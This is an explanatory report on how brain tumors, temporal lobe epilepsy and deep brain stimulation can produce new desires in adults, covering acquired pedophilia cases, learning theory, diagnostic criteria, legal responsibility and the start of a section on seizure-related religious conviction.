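# New desires in adults after brain tumors, epilepsy and brain stimulation

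## What a new desire is and how the brain could acquire one

Adults occasionally acquire a strong new desire after a brain disease or during its treatment, and some lose it when the disease recedes or the treatment changes. *From Neuroscience to Law* (Pernu and Elzein, 2020) describes a Virginia schoolteacher with no record of sexual interest in children who developed such an interest as a tumor displaced part of his frontal lobe. He stopped offending after surgeons removed the tumor. Some people with epilepsy of the temporal lobe, the part of the brain beside the ear, have become intensely religious after a seizure, though they had shown little sign of this before. For *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues (2024) filmed a 73-year-old man with Parkinson's disease who became ecstatic and impulsive as soon as they switched on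 one more contact of an electrode deep in his brain. He calmed down once they restored the old settings.

Some of these three cases may not involve a new desire. The same behavior can come from an old desire that the person no longer holds back, or from no desire at all.

### What counts as a desire

A desire, or want, is a lasting disposition to pursue something and to feel drawn to it. Philosophers disagree about which part of this is essential. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Rival theories put pleasure, attention or reward-based learning at the center, and holistic theories require only that enough of these features occur together. The belief condition in the first theory separates desires from other dispositions.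 A woman who stutters is disposed to stutter, but she does not look for ways to bring a stutter about, so we would not say she wants to. Someone who wants tea will boil a kettle, go out and buy some, or ask a friend. A clinician who suspects a new desire should therefore look for a similar flexibility in how the patient pursues the goal, along with a feeling of attraction and some persistence over time.

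A desire can persist without being constantly on a person's mind. A man can want new skates for two or three months and think of them only now and then. An hour in the clinic without signs of a desire is therefore poor evidence that it has gone. A single impulsive act is also poor evidence of a desire.

Habits can look like desires to an observer. In its oldest and clearest sense, a habit is an automatic response to a stimulus, and it tends to appear when a person's attention is elsewhere. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) retell an anecdote from the psychologist Guthrie, who was recommending apples to a visitor as a way to avoid smoking when the visitor pointed out that Guthrie himself was smoking. Guthrie needed no plan to do this, but people with an addiction often need a new plan every day to get money and then find a seller.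 This is one reason Robinson and Berridge think habit alone cannot explain addiction.

A belief is true if it matches the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. Someone can become convinced that God has spoken to him without wanting anything new as a result, at least for a while. A considered value is what a person endorses on reflection, and it may conflict with what he wants at the moment. The man with the electrode reported this kind of conflict when he described himself as "doing things he wanted to do but also did not want to do."

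### "Wanting" and liking

Being drawn to something and enjoying it can occur separately. Robinson and Berridge use "wanting," in quotation marks, for the pull of a reward and its cues, which often comes in bursts and is not always conscious. Liking is the pleasure of having the thing. The distinction came out of experiments on rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones much as human infants do, so observers can judge pleasure from their faces. Rats that had lost 98 to 99 percent of the dopamine (a chemical messenger) in the brain's reward regions never ate or pursued anything on their own, but their faces showed ordinary pleasure when experimenters put a sweet solution in their mouths.

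Animals can also seek out something they don't seem to like. Experimenters stimulated rats' amygdala, a small structure in the temporal lobe, whenever the animals met a rod that delivered a mildly painful shock. Rats normally avoid such a rod after one or two touches, but these rats kept returning to touch it and climbed over a barrier to reach it. They showed no sign that the shocks had become pleasant.

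*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) also distinguishes "wanting" from cognitive desire, a goal that a person can remember, state and plan for. The two usually agree, and "wanting" makes the goal feel urgent. In addiction they can conflict, and a person may sincerely wish to quit while the "wanting" continues.

Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, calls the dissociation between wanting and liking only apparent. On his theory, a single specification of something as a reward explains both the effort to get it and the emotion on receiving it, which is an efficient arrangement for evolution to have produced. This dispute matters less for neurological patients than for healthy people, because a tumor or an electrode could separate two processes that normally occur together. A patient's pursuit of something is therefore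 weak evidence that he enjoys it.

### Four explanations of a new behavior

Suppose a man of fifty who has never gambled starts spending his evenings in a casino, and doctors then find something wrong in his brain. At least four different changes could have led him to start going.

A patient who starts gambling may have wanted to gamble for years and held back until his restraint weakened. This explanation is called *release*. For example, a drunken reveler wakes a woman at night, and she wants to shout at him but keeps quiet because he might throw rocks at her window. On another night, after several glasses of wine, she shouts. She wanted to shout both times, but the wine weakened her restraint.

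Or his existing taste for risk and excitement may have grown stronger, without his learning anything new about casinos. This is a *gain change*, and hunger is an everyday example. Berridge explains that hunger and thirst act mainly by increasing the attraction of food and water that the animal already values. Severely starved people dream of food and can hardly look away from it.

A *taught want* arises when an altered reward signal trains the brain to want something it did not want before. Most people find their first coffee bitter, but some come to crave it because they felt pleasantly alert after drinking it on many mornings. Robinson and Berridge describe a laboratory version that used the same amygdala stimulation as the shock experiment. Rats that received it with sugar went on to pursue sugar and ignore cocaine, and rats that received it with cocaine did the reverse. Both groups received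 the same stimulation, so what it was paired with must have determined which one the rats pursued.

Finally, the man may have come to believe that he cannot lose. In a *belief-led want*, an altered experience produces a new belief, and the person reasons in the ordinary way from that belief and something he already wanted, such as money, to a new want. For example, a woman who smells gas wants to leave the house, but she stops wanting to when her neighbor tells her that the smell comes from the drains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this route as relatively uncontroversial, with the strength of the new want depending on how strong the old one is and how useful the new means seems.

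Four observations help to tell these explanations apart.

| | Earlier history | Spread to other behavior | Onset | After removal of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | The same want, resisted or hidden | Other restraints fail too, such as manners or spending | As fast as restraint fails | The behavior stops; the want may remain |
| Gain change | Usually some interest in the thing | Several appetites rise or fall together | Fast, with no practice | The want returns to its old strength |
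| Taught want | None needed | Narrow: whatever accompanied the altered signal | Gradual, over repeated encounters | The want persists, then fades if reward no longer follows |
| Belief-led want | An older want that the new one serves | Whatever else the belief recommends | As fast as the conviction forms | The want lasts as long as the belief |

None of these observations is decisive alone. A person's history can mislead because people conceal shameful wants, so having no record of an earlier want is more compatible with release than it seems. History can also hide a change in gain. In an experiment that Berridge reviews, rats learned that a lever signaled a taste as salty as the Dead Sea, and they began to avoid it. When the experimenters induced a salt appetite the rats had never experienced, the lever immediately attracted them. A bodily state had turned a dislike into a want without new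 learning, so a want with no precedent may still come from a change in gain. In such a case, how quickly the want appears is a better guide than history.

The last column also has exceptions. Addictive drugs can cause a change of gain that outlasts their use. Repeated use can leave the dopamine system over-reactive to drug cues, and *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026) restates the claim that the resulting urges can persist for years after the last dose. Urges that appear on dopamine-stimulating drugs for Parkinson's disease fit the table more closely, since they often spread over gambling, shopping and sex in the same patient and typically decline when doctors reduce the dose. Other patients show a mixed pattern. One man's taste for Johnny Cash's music came and went with his stimulator. The object was new, as with a taught want,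 but the taste vanished as quickly as a change of gain would. The explanations can also combine. Robinson and Berridge allow that in addiction a drug may become more "wanted" while damage to the frontal cortex weakens judgment about the consequences.

### How reward teaches a value

The idea of a taught want rests on a theory of learning that is simple enough to write in one line. Let V be a learner's present estimate of how rewarding something is, and let r be the reward that actually arrives. The *prediction error* is the difference, r − V. After each experience the learner corrects its estimate by a fraction α of the error, where α, the learning rate, lies between 0 and 1:

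V becomes V + α(r − V)

Suppose the man in the casino values a slot machine at 0.2, a win counts as 1, and α is 0.1. After a win, the error is 0.8, a tenth of that is 0.08, and the machine's value rises to 0.28. If he kept winning, each win would raise V by less, because V would be closer to 1 and the error would be smaller. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* (2026) applied the same rule to monkeys to test how closely their dopamine signals followed the errors it predicts.

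Under this rule, animals learn nothing from a fully expected reward, and there is good evidence for this. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) traces the idea to Leon Kamin's experiments on rats. Kamin first trained the rats until one cue completely predicted the outcome, then presented a second cue alongside it. The rats did not learn about the second cue, although it came just before the outcome every time. In the 1990s, Schultz, Dayan and Montague argued that dopamine neurons signal the prediction error. Between 55 and 80 percent of the neurons in their monkey experiments fired more at an unexpected reward, did not change at an expected one, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come.

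An experiment by Steinberg and colleagues, which Dudhabhate and Costa also review, comes closest to the medical question. The researchers repeated Kamin's procedure but stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons with light, and this time the animals learned about the second cue because an artificial error signal had replaced a real surprise. If a disease or an electrode raised the same signal in a person, that person could in principle learn to want whatever they were doing at the time. The want could also spread to earlier events. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) describes an extended version of the rule in which a sudden rise in value also raises the value of whatever reliably came before it, so that driving to the casino becomes attractive too.

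Researchers still argue about how much of dopamine's activity the theory covers. Dopamine neurons with different targets behave differently, and dopamine in the nucleus accumbens rises as an animal nears a reward that it fully expects, which looks more like motivation than error (though a modified model can explain the rise). There is also direct evidence that dopamine motivates. Berridge describes rats that had learned to associate a sound with reward. Injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, which releases dopamine there, increased their bursts of effort when they heard the sound, even though no reward came during the test. They could not have been learning from new rewards, so this was a change of gain. Dopamine is therefore part of both explanations, and finding that a treatment raised a patient's dopamine does not settle which one applies.

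### The brain regions involved

The *orbitofrontal cortex*, on the underside of the frontal lobe above the eye sockets, helps value outcomes and restrain behavior, so damage there could release behavior that had been restrained or change what the person values. The *nucleus accumbens*, deep in the front of the brain, is a main target of the dopamine neurons. In most parts of it, stimulation with drugs raises only "wanting," but a small "hotspot" can also amplify pleasure. The hotspot is about a cubic millimeter in a rat and perhaps a cubic centimeter in a person.

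The *subthalamic nucleus* is smaller and lies further back. It helps hold back action, and surgeons often place electrodes there to treat Parkinson's disease. Its upper, outer part is involved mainly in movement, while its lower, inner part, only a few millimeters away, has more to do with emotion and motivation.

The *temporal lobe* contains the hippocampus, which is essential for memory, the *amygdala*, which helps attach good or bad value to things and places, and areas that give sights and sounds their meaning. The *hypothalamus*, at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst and sexual behavior. In the 1960s experimenters found that passing a current through its outer part could make a rat suddenly eat, drink, mate or care for young, and psychiatric patients with similar electrodes reported sudden sexual urges or urges to drink.

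### What tumors, seizures and electrodes do to tissue

Because the skull is rigid, a growing tumor presses on nearby brain tissue and pushes it aside. It also causes swelling, and some kinds grow in among healthy cells and destroy them. A tumor can irritate the cortex enough to cause seizures. Many tumors develop over months or years, which gives the brain time to adapt and makes it hard to tell when a change in behavior began. Surgery can relieve pressure and swelling, sometimes within days, but it can't restore dead cells.

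In a seizure, large numbers of neurons fire in abnormal synchrony. During this *ictal* period, the person may feel fear, bliss or a sense of presence that nothing in the surroundings explains. In the *postictal* period that follows, the exhausted tissue works poorly for hours or days, and confusion or psychosis can follow. A trait that lasts through the *interictal* period, the time between seizures, needs some explanation besides the abnormal firing itself, such as connections that repeated seizures have altered or beliefs that the person formed from what they felt.

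Deep brain stimulation (DBS) sends continuous electrical pulses through implanted electrodes. The pulses excite nearby nerve fibers and disrupt the local cells' own rhythm, so "switching a region on" is only a loose description. Clinicians choose which of the several contacts along each electrode's tip are active, and set the voltage, the length of each pulse and the number of pulses per second. Before the filmed test in the study by Coutinho and colleagues, the left electrode ran on contact 2 at 2.8 volts, with 180 pulses per second, each lasting 60 microseconds. The team then added contact 1, slightly lower down, and reduced the voltage to 2.5. The man's score on a mood scale, where higher numbers mean a worse mood, fell from 43 to −4, then rose to 46 when the team restored the original settings. In a computer model, the current spread further into the lower, inner part of the nucleus with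 the changed settings.

### What one patient can show

A single case can show that something happens. It can also give good evidence of a cause when doctors can remove the suspected cause and bring it back, as Coutinho and colleagues did. Contact 1 on the left was active in all three episodes the man had over about a year, and each ended after a change of settings. Doctors can rarely run such a test with tumors. They usually compare the patient before and after surgery, and arrest, hospital care and therapy may fall within the same few weeks.

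Even the filmed case left much uncertain. The man had once become hypersexual on a higher dose of his Parkinson's medication, before he had electrodes, so the current may have revived an old susceptibility. The clinicians first blamed the right electrode and changed their minds only after reviewing every setting they had tried. They never tested either electrode alone, because the patient was in distress. The right electrode reached the emotional part of the nucleus about as much as the left one did, but had little effect on his mood.

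Only group studies can show how often such changes occur, because they count the patients who stayed the same as well as those who changed. Coutinho and colleagues give a range of roughly 4 to 15 percent for elevated mood after stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus. Group studies are also needed to show that damage in one place leads to one kind of change, since journals seldom publish cases in which a patient's character stayed the same after a tumor. Pernu and Elzein contrast the best-known cases of frontal damage, in which patients lost restraint, with the case of a violent and antisocial man who shot himself through the jaw with a crossbow. The bolt injured his prefrontal cortex, and he became docile, sociable and inappropriately cheerful.

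## Loss of restraint and the orbitofrontal tumor case

In 2000 the Virginia schoolteacher, a man of about 40, began collecting sex magazines and visiting pornographic websites, and he gave much of his attention to images of children and adolescents. He later told his doctors that "the pleasure principle overrode" everything else, according to CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior*. When he started making advances toward his young stepdaughter, his wife called the police. A court convicted him of child molestation. He then entered a twelve-step program for sexual addiction but failed because he could not stop asking for sexual favors.

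The day before his sentencing he walked into a hospital emergency room with a headache. He was distraught, talked of suicide, said he was afraid he would rape his landlady, and propositioned the nurses. By the next day he also had symptoms that bad character could not explain. The Hook's *Pedophile fix*, a fuller version of the same Associated Press story, mentions trouble walking and repeated loss of bladder control, and Pernu and Elzein add that he seemed unconcerned about the incontinence. An MRI scan showed an egg-sized tumor displacing his right orbitofrontal cortex. Surgeons removed it within days.

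His bodily control returned to normal and the urges faded. The judge allowed him to complete a Sexaholics Anonymous program, which kept him out of prison, and he later moved back in with his wife and stepdaughter. About a year later the headaches returned, and he secretly began collecting pornography again. A scan showed that the tumor had partly regrown. Surgeons operated again, and the urges subsided.

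Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow, the neurologists who treated him, published the case in *Archives of Neurology* in 2003. The title of their report also mentions constructional apraxia, a difficulty with drawing or assembling shapes. This was probably not the first reported case to link damage in this region with pedophilia, although the two neurologists believed it was, according to the University of Virginia. *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia* (Joyal, 2023) lists two older reports, from 1972 and 1978, of men with tumors in the right frontal lobe.

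The schoolteacher knew that what he was doing was wrong, but this knowledge no longer stopped him. *Law & Neuroscience* (2015), a post from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center for health law, reports that he admitted it was wrong. Swerdlow told reporters the same, and added that the man did not think there was anything wrong with him. He also hid his relapse, which suggests that he understood how others would see it. The tumor had not led him to believe that sex with children was acceptable, so a belief-led want probably does not explain his case.

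### From remission and relapse to a cause

The argument that the tumor caused his behavior has four premises:

1. Before the tumor affected his brain, the man had shown no sexual interest in children.
2. The interest appeared while the tumor was pressing on his frontal lobe.
3. It went away after surgeons removed the tumor, came back when the tumor regrew, and went away again after the second operation.
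4. No other possible cause came and went on the same schedule.

If all four are true, the tumor was very probably what Pernu and Elzein call a difference-maker, meaning the behavior would not have occurred without it.

The scan that revealed the tumor came after the man's conviction, so his doctors had to infer that the tumor was already large enough to affect his behavior in 2000. The two operations provide much stronger evidence that the tumor played a role. His headaches also returned at about the time of the relapse, as we would expect if one growing tumor caused both.

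Most doubts about the argument concern the fourth premise. Arrest, the prospect of prison and a therapy program could each have changed the man's behavior after the first operation. But he had already failed a similar program while the tumor was still in place and his sentencing was approaching, so therapy and fear were not enough on their own. He was living at home again when he relapsed and presumably had more privacy, which could explain the relapse. But it would not explain why the urges subsided after the second operation.

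The evidence for both remissions is also weak. The man had collected pornography in secret and had strong reasons to tell his doctors he had stopped, so his own account is unreliable. The story in The Hook appeared a year after the second operation, when Swerdlow could say only that the man had kept out of trouble so far. Even so, if the tumor played no part, it would be a remarkable coincidence that both removals were followed by remission, with a relapse and a regrown tumor in between.

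A cause can make the difference without being enough by itself. Patrick Kelly, then chairman of neurosurgery at New York University, told the Associated Press that he had seen tumors make people hyperactive, forgetful or apathetic, but had never seen one turn someone into a pedophile. In *Acquired Pedophilia*, Scarpazza, Costa and colleagues (2023) apply an idea from philosophy to such cases, that a cause can be an indispensable part of a combination that produces an effect, even though other combinations could have produced it too. For example, a dropped match starts a fire only if there is something dry to burn. In the schoolteacher's case, the other part might have been an attraction he already had.

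### A new attraction or an old one

Burns told the Associated Press that the tumor might have released urges the man already had, and that "we just don't know." The Hook's version of that story reported that the man had not had any abnormal sexual urges for most of his life, whereas the CBS News version reported only that he did not remember having any. The CBS wording is safer, because only the man himself could have known. Neither version rules out an ordinary interest in adult pornography, which would make the change in 2000 look less abrupt. *The Neurobiology and Psychology of Pedophilia*, a research review, suggests that his behavior could have expressed an underlying pedophilic orientation.

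After surgery, the man found that the urges themselves were gone, the Petrie-Flom Center reports. If the tumor had only weakened his restraint, removing it should have restored the restraint but left the desire. His account fits better with the idea that the tumor raised his sexual drive, which fell back once the pressure was removed. It also counts against the idea that he had learned the desire by rewarding himself with these images over a long time, because a learned desire should have outlasted the operation, at least for a while. But again we have only his word, and a man who wants to go home to his family has good reason to say an urge is gone when he has only regained control of it.

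Joyal's review collects 64 cases of acquired pedophilia from 29 publications. The term means sexual behavior or urges toward children that first appear with a neurological disease. The average age at onset was 52.8 years, whereas developmental pedophilia, which has no known neurological cause, usually appears in adolescence or early adulthood. Of the 64 patients, 26 had a documented sexual history, and 21 of those 26 (81 percent) had shown no earlier sexual interest in children.

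Joyal concludes that brain disease does not truly change sexual interests in these patients, although the evidence seems at first to favor a new attraction. Most of them also committed other impulsive acts, sexual and nonsexual, and he thinks the offenses against children were part of a general loss of inhibition or of hypersexuality, a sexual drive far above the person's earlier level. He points out that case reports usually record a patient's actions but seldom his fantasies, so they are poor evidence that the patient was attracted to children.

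The 81 percent is also less certain than it seems. The other 38 of the 64 patients have no usable history, and 24 of them come from a single 1947 report on people who had survived encephalitis lethargica, an epidemic inflammation of the brain. The share of all 64 with no earlier interest could be anywhere from a third, if all 38 had been attracted to children before they fell ill, to 92 percent, if none had. Doctors may also be more willing to publish a case when the patient's past shows no sign of such an interest, because the change is more striking.

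These limits assume that every recorded denial is true. People have strong reasons to deny a sexual interest in children, particularly when facing trial, and a wife or colleague can't report an interest that a man never mentioned. *Pedophilia and Temporal Lobe Disturbances* (Mendez, Chow and colleagues, 2000) describes two professional men whose sexual activity increased late in life, one with a dementia of the frontal and temporal lobes and the other with scarring in both hippocampi. One of them denied any interest in children, although his family reported that he had abused a child some 35 years earlier. If seven of the 21 denials in Joyal's review were false, the figure would drop from 81 to 54 percent.

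Mendez and Shapira later reported these two men again in a series of eight, which also included patients with Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and Huntington's disease. In Joyal's tabulation, two of the eight had an earlier interest in children, three had none, and three had no recorded history. Two of the five with a recorded history is about twice the rate in the review as a whole. The numbers are far too small to prove anything, but Mendez and colleagues had some reason to suggest that hypersexuality from brain disease can unmask a predisposition.

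### Why children?

Weak restraint explains why a man acts on a desire but not what he desires. A man attracted only to adults who loses his inhibitions would be expected to harass adults, and some patients do. *Out-of-Control Sexual Behavior in an Orbitofrontal Cortex-Damaged Elderly Patient* describes a patient who made uncontrolled advances toward younger women after damage to the same region, on the same side, as the schoolteacher's. This patient scored within the normal range on an impulsiveness questionnaire and on most tests of planning and reasoning.

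Some people with acquired pedophilia seem to be impulsive only in their sexual behavior. One of Mendez and Shapira's patients, a 59-year-old man, took a dopamine-stimulating drug for Parkinson's disease and had had surgery on the right globus pallidus, a structure involved in movement. He touched his young granddaughter sexually and made constant demands on his wife, yet his attention and executive functions were excellent. Joyal comments that his impulsivity seemed limited to sex. The man in the 1978 report, who had a frontal tumor, was apathetic and depressed and showed no sign of impulsiveness outside his sexual behavior.

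Loss of restraint could still explain these cases if the children were simply the people nearest to hand. Many of the victims in Joyal's review were daughters, stepdaughters, grandchildren or nephews, and a man who has stopped choosing carefully may approach whoever is in the house. The schoolteacher's case is harder to explain this way. He propositioned nurses, which was unselective, but he also searched for images of children online, where images of adults were just as easy to find. His collection is therefore better evidence of an attraction to children than his advances at home are.

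Joyal offers another answer, based on a model of sexual arousal that he and his colleagues updated using brain imaging studies. The model divides inhibition into three parts. The first keeps arousal from arising in everyday life. The second, called devaluation, makes a person or situation less sexually relevant when it is inappropriate. The third keeps the person from acting on arousal. In the model, devaluation involves the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex. If it fails, a man might begin to respond sexually to people he had never responded to before.

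This account would explain the choice of object without a hidden attraction, but it creates a problem for Joyal's conclusion. If the filter had always worked so early that the man never felt drawn to a child, he had no desire to restrain, and he first felt the attraction when the filter failed. Joyal would still call this disinhibition. As this report uses the term, release requires an earlier desire, so this case is closer to a gain change that raised a response from zero. Part of the dispute between release and new attraction is therefore about what to call such a case. The rest could be tested by asking patients about their sexual fantasies, as Joyal proposes, since a man who acts only on opportunity should have none about children.

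In 63 of the 64 cases, the patient was a man. Joyal acknowledges that if damage to the frontal and temporal lobes simply removed a filter or a brake, women with the same damage should behave in the same way. He suggests that hormones or genes connected with sex drive may make the difference, or damage to deeper structures such as the amygdala. Defenders of release have a simpler explanation, that perhaps only people who already had the attraction are at risk. This would fit with the fact that developmental pedophilia is also overwhelmingly male, and that the vast majority of people with neurological disease never abuse a child. I think release has the advantage here, though a general difference in sex drive could produce the same pattern.

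Learning may also be involved in some cases. Four of Joyal's patients took dopamine-stimulating drugs for Parkinson's disease. Scarpazza and colleagues mention animal research in which increased dopamine activity during learning produced similar sexual responses without brain damage. Such a desire would be learned, but no one has shown this in a patient.

### The pediatrician and the epilepsy patient

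An Italian case bears more directly on whether a tumor can change whom a person desires. *An unusual case of acquired pedophilic behavior following compression of orbitofrontal cortex* (Sartori, Scarpazza and Codognotto, 2016) describes a 64-year-old pediatrician with a clivus chordoma, a slow-growing tumor that starts in the bone at the base of the skull. The tumor was pressing on his orbitofrontal cortex and hypothalamus. Police arrested him after he abused a girl in a kindergarten doctor's office with the door wide open, and he did not seem to grasp how serious this was.

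The change was gradual. Atlas of Science's *Pedophilia emerging in a 64 years old pediatrician* reports that his wife had noticed irritability about two years earlier, and then small lapses. He stole postcards from museum shops, and one night he looked at adult pornography without caring whether anyone caught him. These lapses are what we would expect from release, since several restraints failed together and some had nothing to do with sex.

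But his doctors did not think frontal damage could explain why children had become the object of his behavior, and they proposed that pressure on the hypothalamus had altered the attraction itself. This is possible, because the hypothalamus helps regulate sexual behavior, but it is not a general explanation. The schoolteacher developed the same interest, and accounts of his scan mention only frontal damage. *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* links the scattered damage of 19 such patients to a shared network, but most people with damage in those places never become attracted to children.

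Pietro Pietrini, a psychiatrist who examined the pediatrician for the court case, gave the most natural argument for a new attraction. In Fox News' *Neuroscience in court*, he said that the man had seen tens of thousands of children over some thirty years without a problem, and asked why someone like that should suddenly change so drastically. But this is a record of behavior, and a pediatrician with a lifelong attraction and good self-control would have had the same one.

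Julie Devinsky, Oliver Sacks and Orrin Devinsky described a patient who differs from both men because surgery was the suspected cause of his behavior, not the cure. He was 51, and surgeons had removed tissue from his right temporal lobe to treat epilepsy. Afterwards he began using child pornography, in which he had shown no earlier interest, and spent much of his time on other pornography. He also overate and became irritable and easily distracted. His doctors diagnosed Klüver–Bucy syndrome, named after two researchers who saw monkeys become indiscriminate in sex and eating after losing their temporal lobes.

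A gain change looks more plausible here than a loss of restraint, since hunger and sexual drive rose together. Joyal's review includes another man who became hypersexual and craved candy after surgeons removed part of his right temporal lobe. However, neither an increase in drive nor a loss of restraint explains why the sexual interest was in children. Surgeons also cannot put the removed tissue back, so the epilepsy patient's doctors could not make the kind of comparison that makes the schoolteacher's case persuasive.

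### How clinicians tell the two kinds apart

A doctor who suspects a neurological cause has few established criteria to go on. Scarpazza and colleagues tried to supply some with the Delphi method, in which experts vote on statements, see how the others voted, and then vote again on the unsettled ones. Thirteen researchers who had published cases of acquired pedophilia answered open questions, from which the organizers wrote 72 statements. A second group, recruited from the editors of scientific journals, voted on the result. A statement passed only if at least 75 percent of each group agreed. Some of the proposed signs passed and others did not:

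| Proposed sign of acquired pedophilia | Researchers who agreed | Editors who agreed | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later onset than developmental pedophilia | 100% | 91.4% | Yes |
| Other neurological symptoms | 100% | 87% | Yes |
| No interest or urges shown before the disease | 92.3% | 82.6% | Yes |
| Poor impulse control in most cases | 92.3% | 78.3% | Yes |
| Unselective choice of partner, or hypersexuality | 84.6% | 87% | Yes |
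| No grooming of victims | 84.6% | 78.3% | Yes |
| No active search for victims | 77% | 78.3% | Yes |
| No constant thoughts about victims | 77% | 60.9% | No |
| Offenses in open or crowded places | 61.6% | 60.9% | No |
| No aggression beyond the sexual offense | 69.3% | 47.8% | No |

The panel also agreed that pedophilia cannot be the only symptom of a brain disease, that the damage should be plainly visible (early frontotemporal dementia is an exception), and that the urges should begin at about the same time as the disease. These are sensible rules for deciding whom to send for a scan.

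The criteria are less secure as findings. Only 40 of the 560 invited editors took part, and the 77 percent of researchers was only ten people. Swerdlow, Orrin Devinsky and Sartori were all on the panel, so the criteria are partly based on what they had seen in their own patients. Some statements passed only after the organizers softened them. 54 percent of the researchers agreed that any lesion affecting the hypothalamus could cause acquired pedophilia, but 92 percent accepted that such lesions could contribute to it.

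The famous cases don't fit the list perfectly either. The panel expected offenders with a brain disease not to try to hide the abuse, yet the schoolteacher hid his relapse. The pediatrician left the door open, but he also photographed his offenses and filmed three of them, which is hard to explain as a momentary impulse.

The list of criteria also doesn't establish whether the attraction is new. The panel defined acquired pedophilia as occurring in people who had never "manifested" such interests, but acknowledged in the same paper that some patients admit to an earlier attraction on which they never acted. The criteria identify a break in behavior, which can result from either a new desire or a loss of restraint over an old one.

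### Responsibility

Courts must decide cases before this dispute is settled. Criminal guilt generally requires a guilty mind as well as a harmful act, and a defendant may lack a guilty mind because he does not understand that the act is wrong or because he cannot stop himself. The Delphi panel agreed that brain disease can damage either understanding or self-control while sparing the other. The pediatrician seemed not to understand that the acts were wrong, but the schoolteacher understood, so any excuse for him must rest on a loss of control.

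Loss of control is hard to prove. At the sentencing of the epilepsy patient, the prosecution argued that he had restrained himself at work and so could have restrained himself at home. The best reply is that self-control depends on circumstances. A person with weak inhibition may manage in an office, where he has colleagues, tasks and the risk of immediate discovery, but fail when he is tired and alone with a computer. The patient's conduct at work shows that he kept some control, but not that he had as much of it at home as he had before the operation. The prosecution's point still has some force, because if he could control himself during the workday, he could have used some of that time to tell his doctor what was happening.

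A visible lesion does not prove loss of control either. Scarpazza and colleagues cite the Italian serial killer Gianfranco Stevanin, who had a large frontal injury but was fully able to control his impulses. Every editor on the panel agreed that a neurological condition is not enough for an insanity verdict, and that experts must assess how it affects the individual defendant's moral reasoning and impulse control. Pernu and Elzein similarly argue that a cause in the brain is not an excuse in itself, because all behavior depends on the brain and everyone would then be excused. A scan helps a defendant only when separate evidence from his behavior already suggests that he had lost control. Tumors are stronger evidence than most brain differences because they have a clear location and a physical origin, and because the person can be compared with his earlier self.

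Scarpazza, Pennati and Sartori (2018), in *Mental Insanity Assessment of Pedophilia*, describe two defendants who they think met this standard. One, a retired tradesman of over 70, served a prison term for touching a boy and did the same to another boy a year after his release. By then he was also stealing umbrellas, buying expired food and labeling every object in his house, and doctors had diagnosed possible frontotemporal dementia. The other, a man in his sixties, had a large tumor pressing on the right frontal and parietal lobes. According to the court's expert, his offenses began when the tumor reached a critical size. No scan from that time exists, so the expert in effect inferred the critical size from the date of the offenses. Psychiatrists did not examine the man until nine months after surgery, when he understood that he had done wrong but still did badly on tests of inhibition.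 They could not establish what he had understood at the time of the offenses.

An Italian court was skeptical of such reasoning in the pediatrician's case, where the defense experts attributed his behavior to the pressure on his hypothalamus. *On the Stand. Another Episode of Neuroscience and Law Discussion From Italy* (2013) describes the decision as the first in the country to question the legal relevance of neuroscientific evidence, which had influenced the verdicts in three earlier trials. The paper welcomes the court's attention to how uncertain the science still is. Pellegrini's reply, *The Role of Neuroscience in the Evaluation of Mental Insanity* (2018), defends the experts' report and argues that neuroscience can reduce uncertainty when it supplements a psychiatric examination.

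The Delphi panel considered it legally unimportant whether a patient had felt the attraction before his illness but never acted on it. In the panel's view, if he used to choose not to act and the disease took that choice away, then the disease caused the change, and the law should judge him by his behavior. This seems right for blame for the offense. Joyal likewise holds that damaged control should reduce responsibility even when the offender knew he was doing wrong.

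Whether the patient had the attraction before the tumor matters much more for what happens after treatment. If the tumor weakened his restraint over a desire he already had, he may still have that desire when he leaves the hospital. Whether he is safe around children then depends on how well his restraint recovers and whether the tumor returns. The schoolteacher went home to the stepdaughter he had molested, and within about a year the tumor was growing again.

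## Religious conviction in temporal lobe epilepsy

The schoolteacher's tumor changed what he pursued, apparently without changing his beliefs. In some people with temporal lobe epilepsy, beliefs seem to change first. During a seizure or in the hours after it, they become certain that God is present or has given them a task, and then they begin to pray, preach or look for a church. Doctors call this *hyperreligiosity* when a person's concern with religion is far stronger than their earlier life or surroundings would explain.

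Physicians linked epilepsy with religious conviction long before brain scans existed. *Sudden Religious Conversions in Temporal Lobe Epilepsy* (Dewhurst and Beard, 1970) retells a case that the physician Howden published in the early 1870s. After a fit, Howden's patient believed he was in heaven, and it took three days for him to feel that his body and soul had reunited. He declared himself a converted man and was sure he would have no more fits. Nineteenth-century French physicians had a simpler explanation for why patients were religious. They thought epilepsy disabled and isolated people, who then had more need of religion's comfort. This could happen without any unusual experience, so the fact that people with epilepsy are often devout isn't enough to show that seizures are the cause.

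### Certainty during a seizure

Bazarra Castro, Martínez Macho and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Neural Pathways of Faith*, describe a 53-year-old woman who considered herself an atheist and had no interest in spirituality. She had had headaches for six months and felt a brief déjà vu five or six times a day. A scan showed a meningioma, a tumor of the membranes around the brain, touching the inner side of her right temporal lobe. The tissue next to the tumor was badly swollen. Her doctors prescribed levetiracetam, an anti-seizure drug, which made the déjà vu less frequent. In the following weeks, she began having a different kind of attack. Once or twice a day, for several minutes, she was absolutely certain that God existed, and she felt safe, as if she had received a revelation. She prayed spontaneously, bought a rosary and took up daily religious practice.

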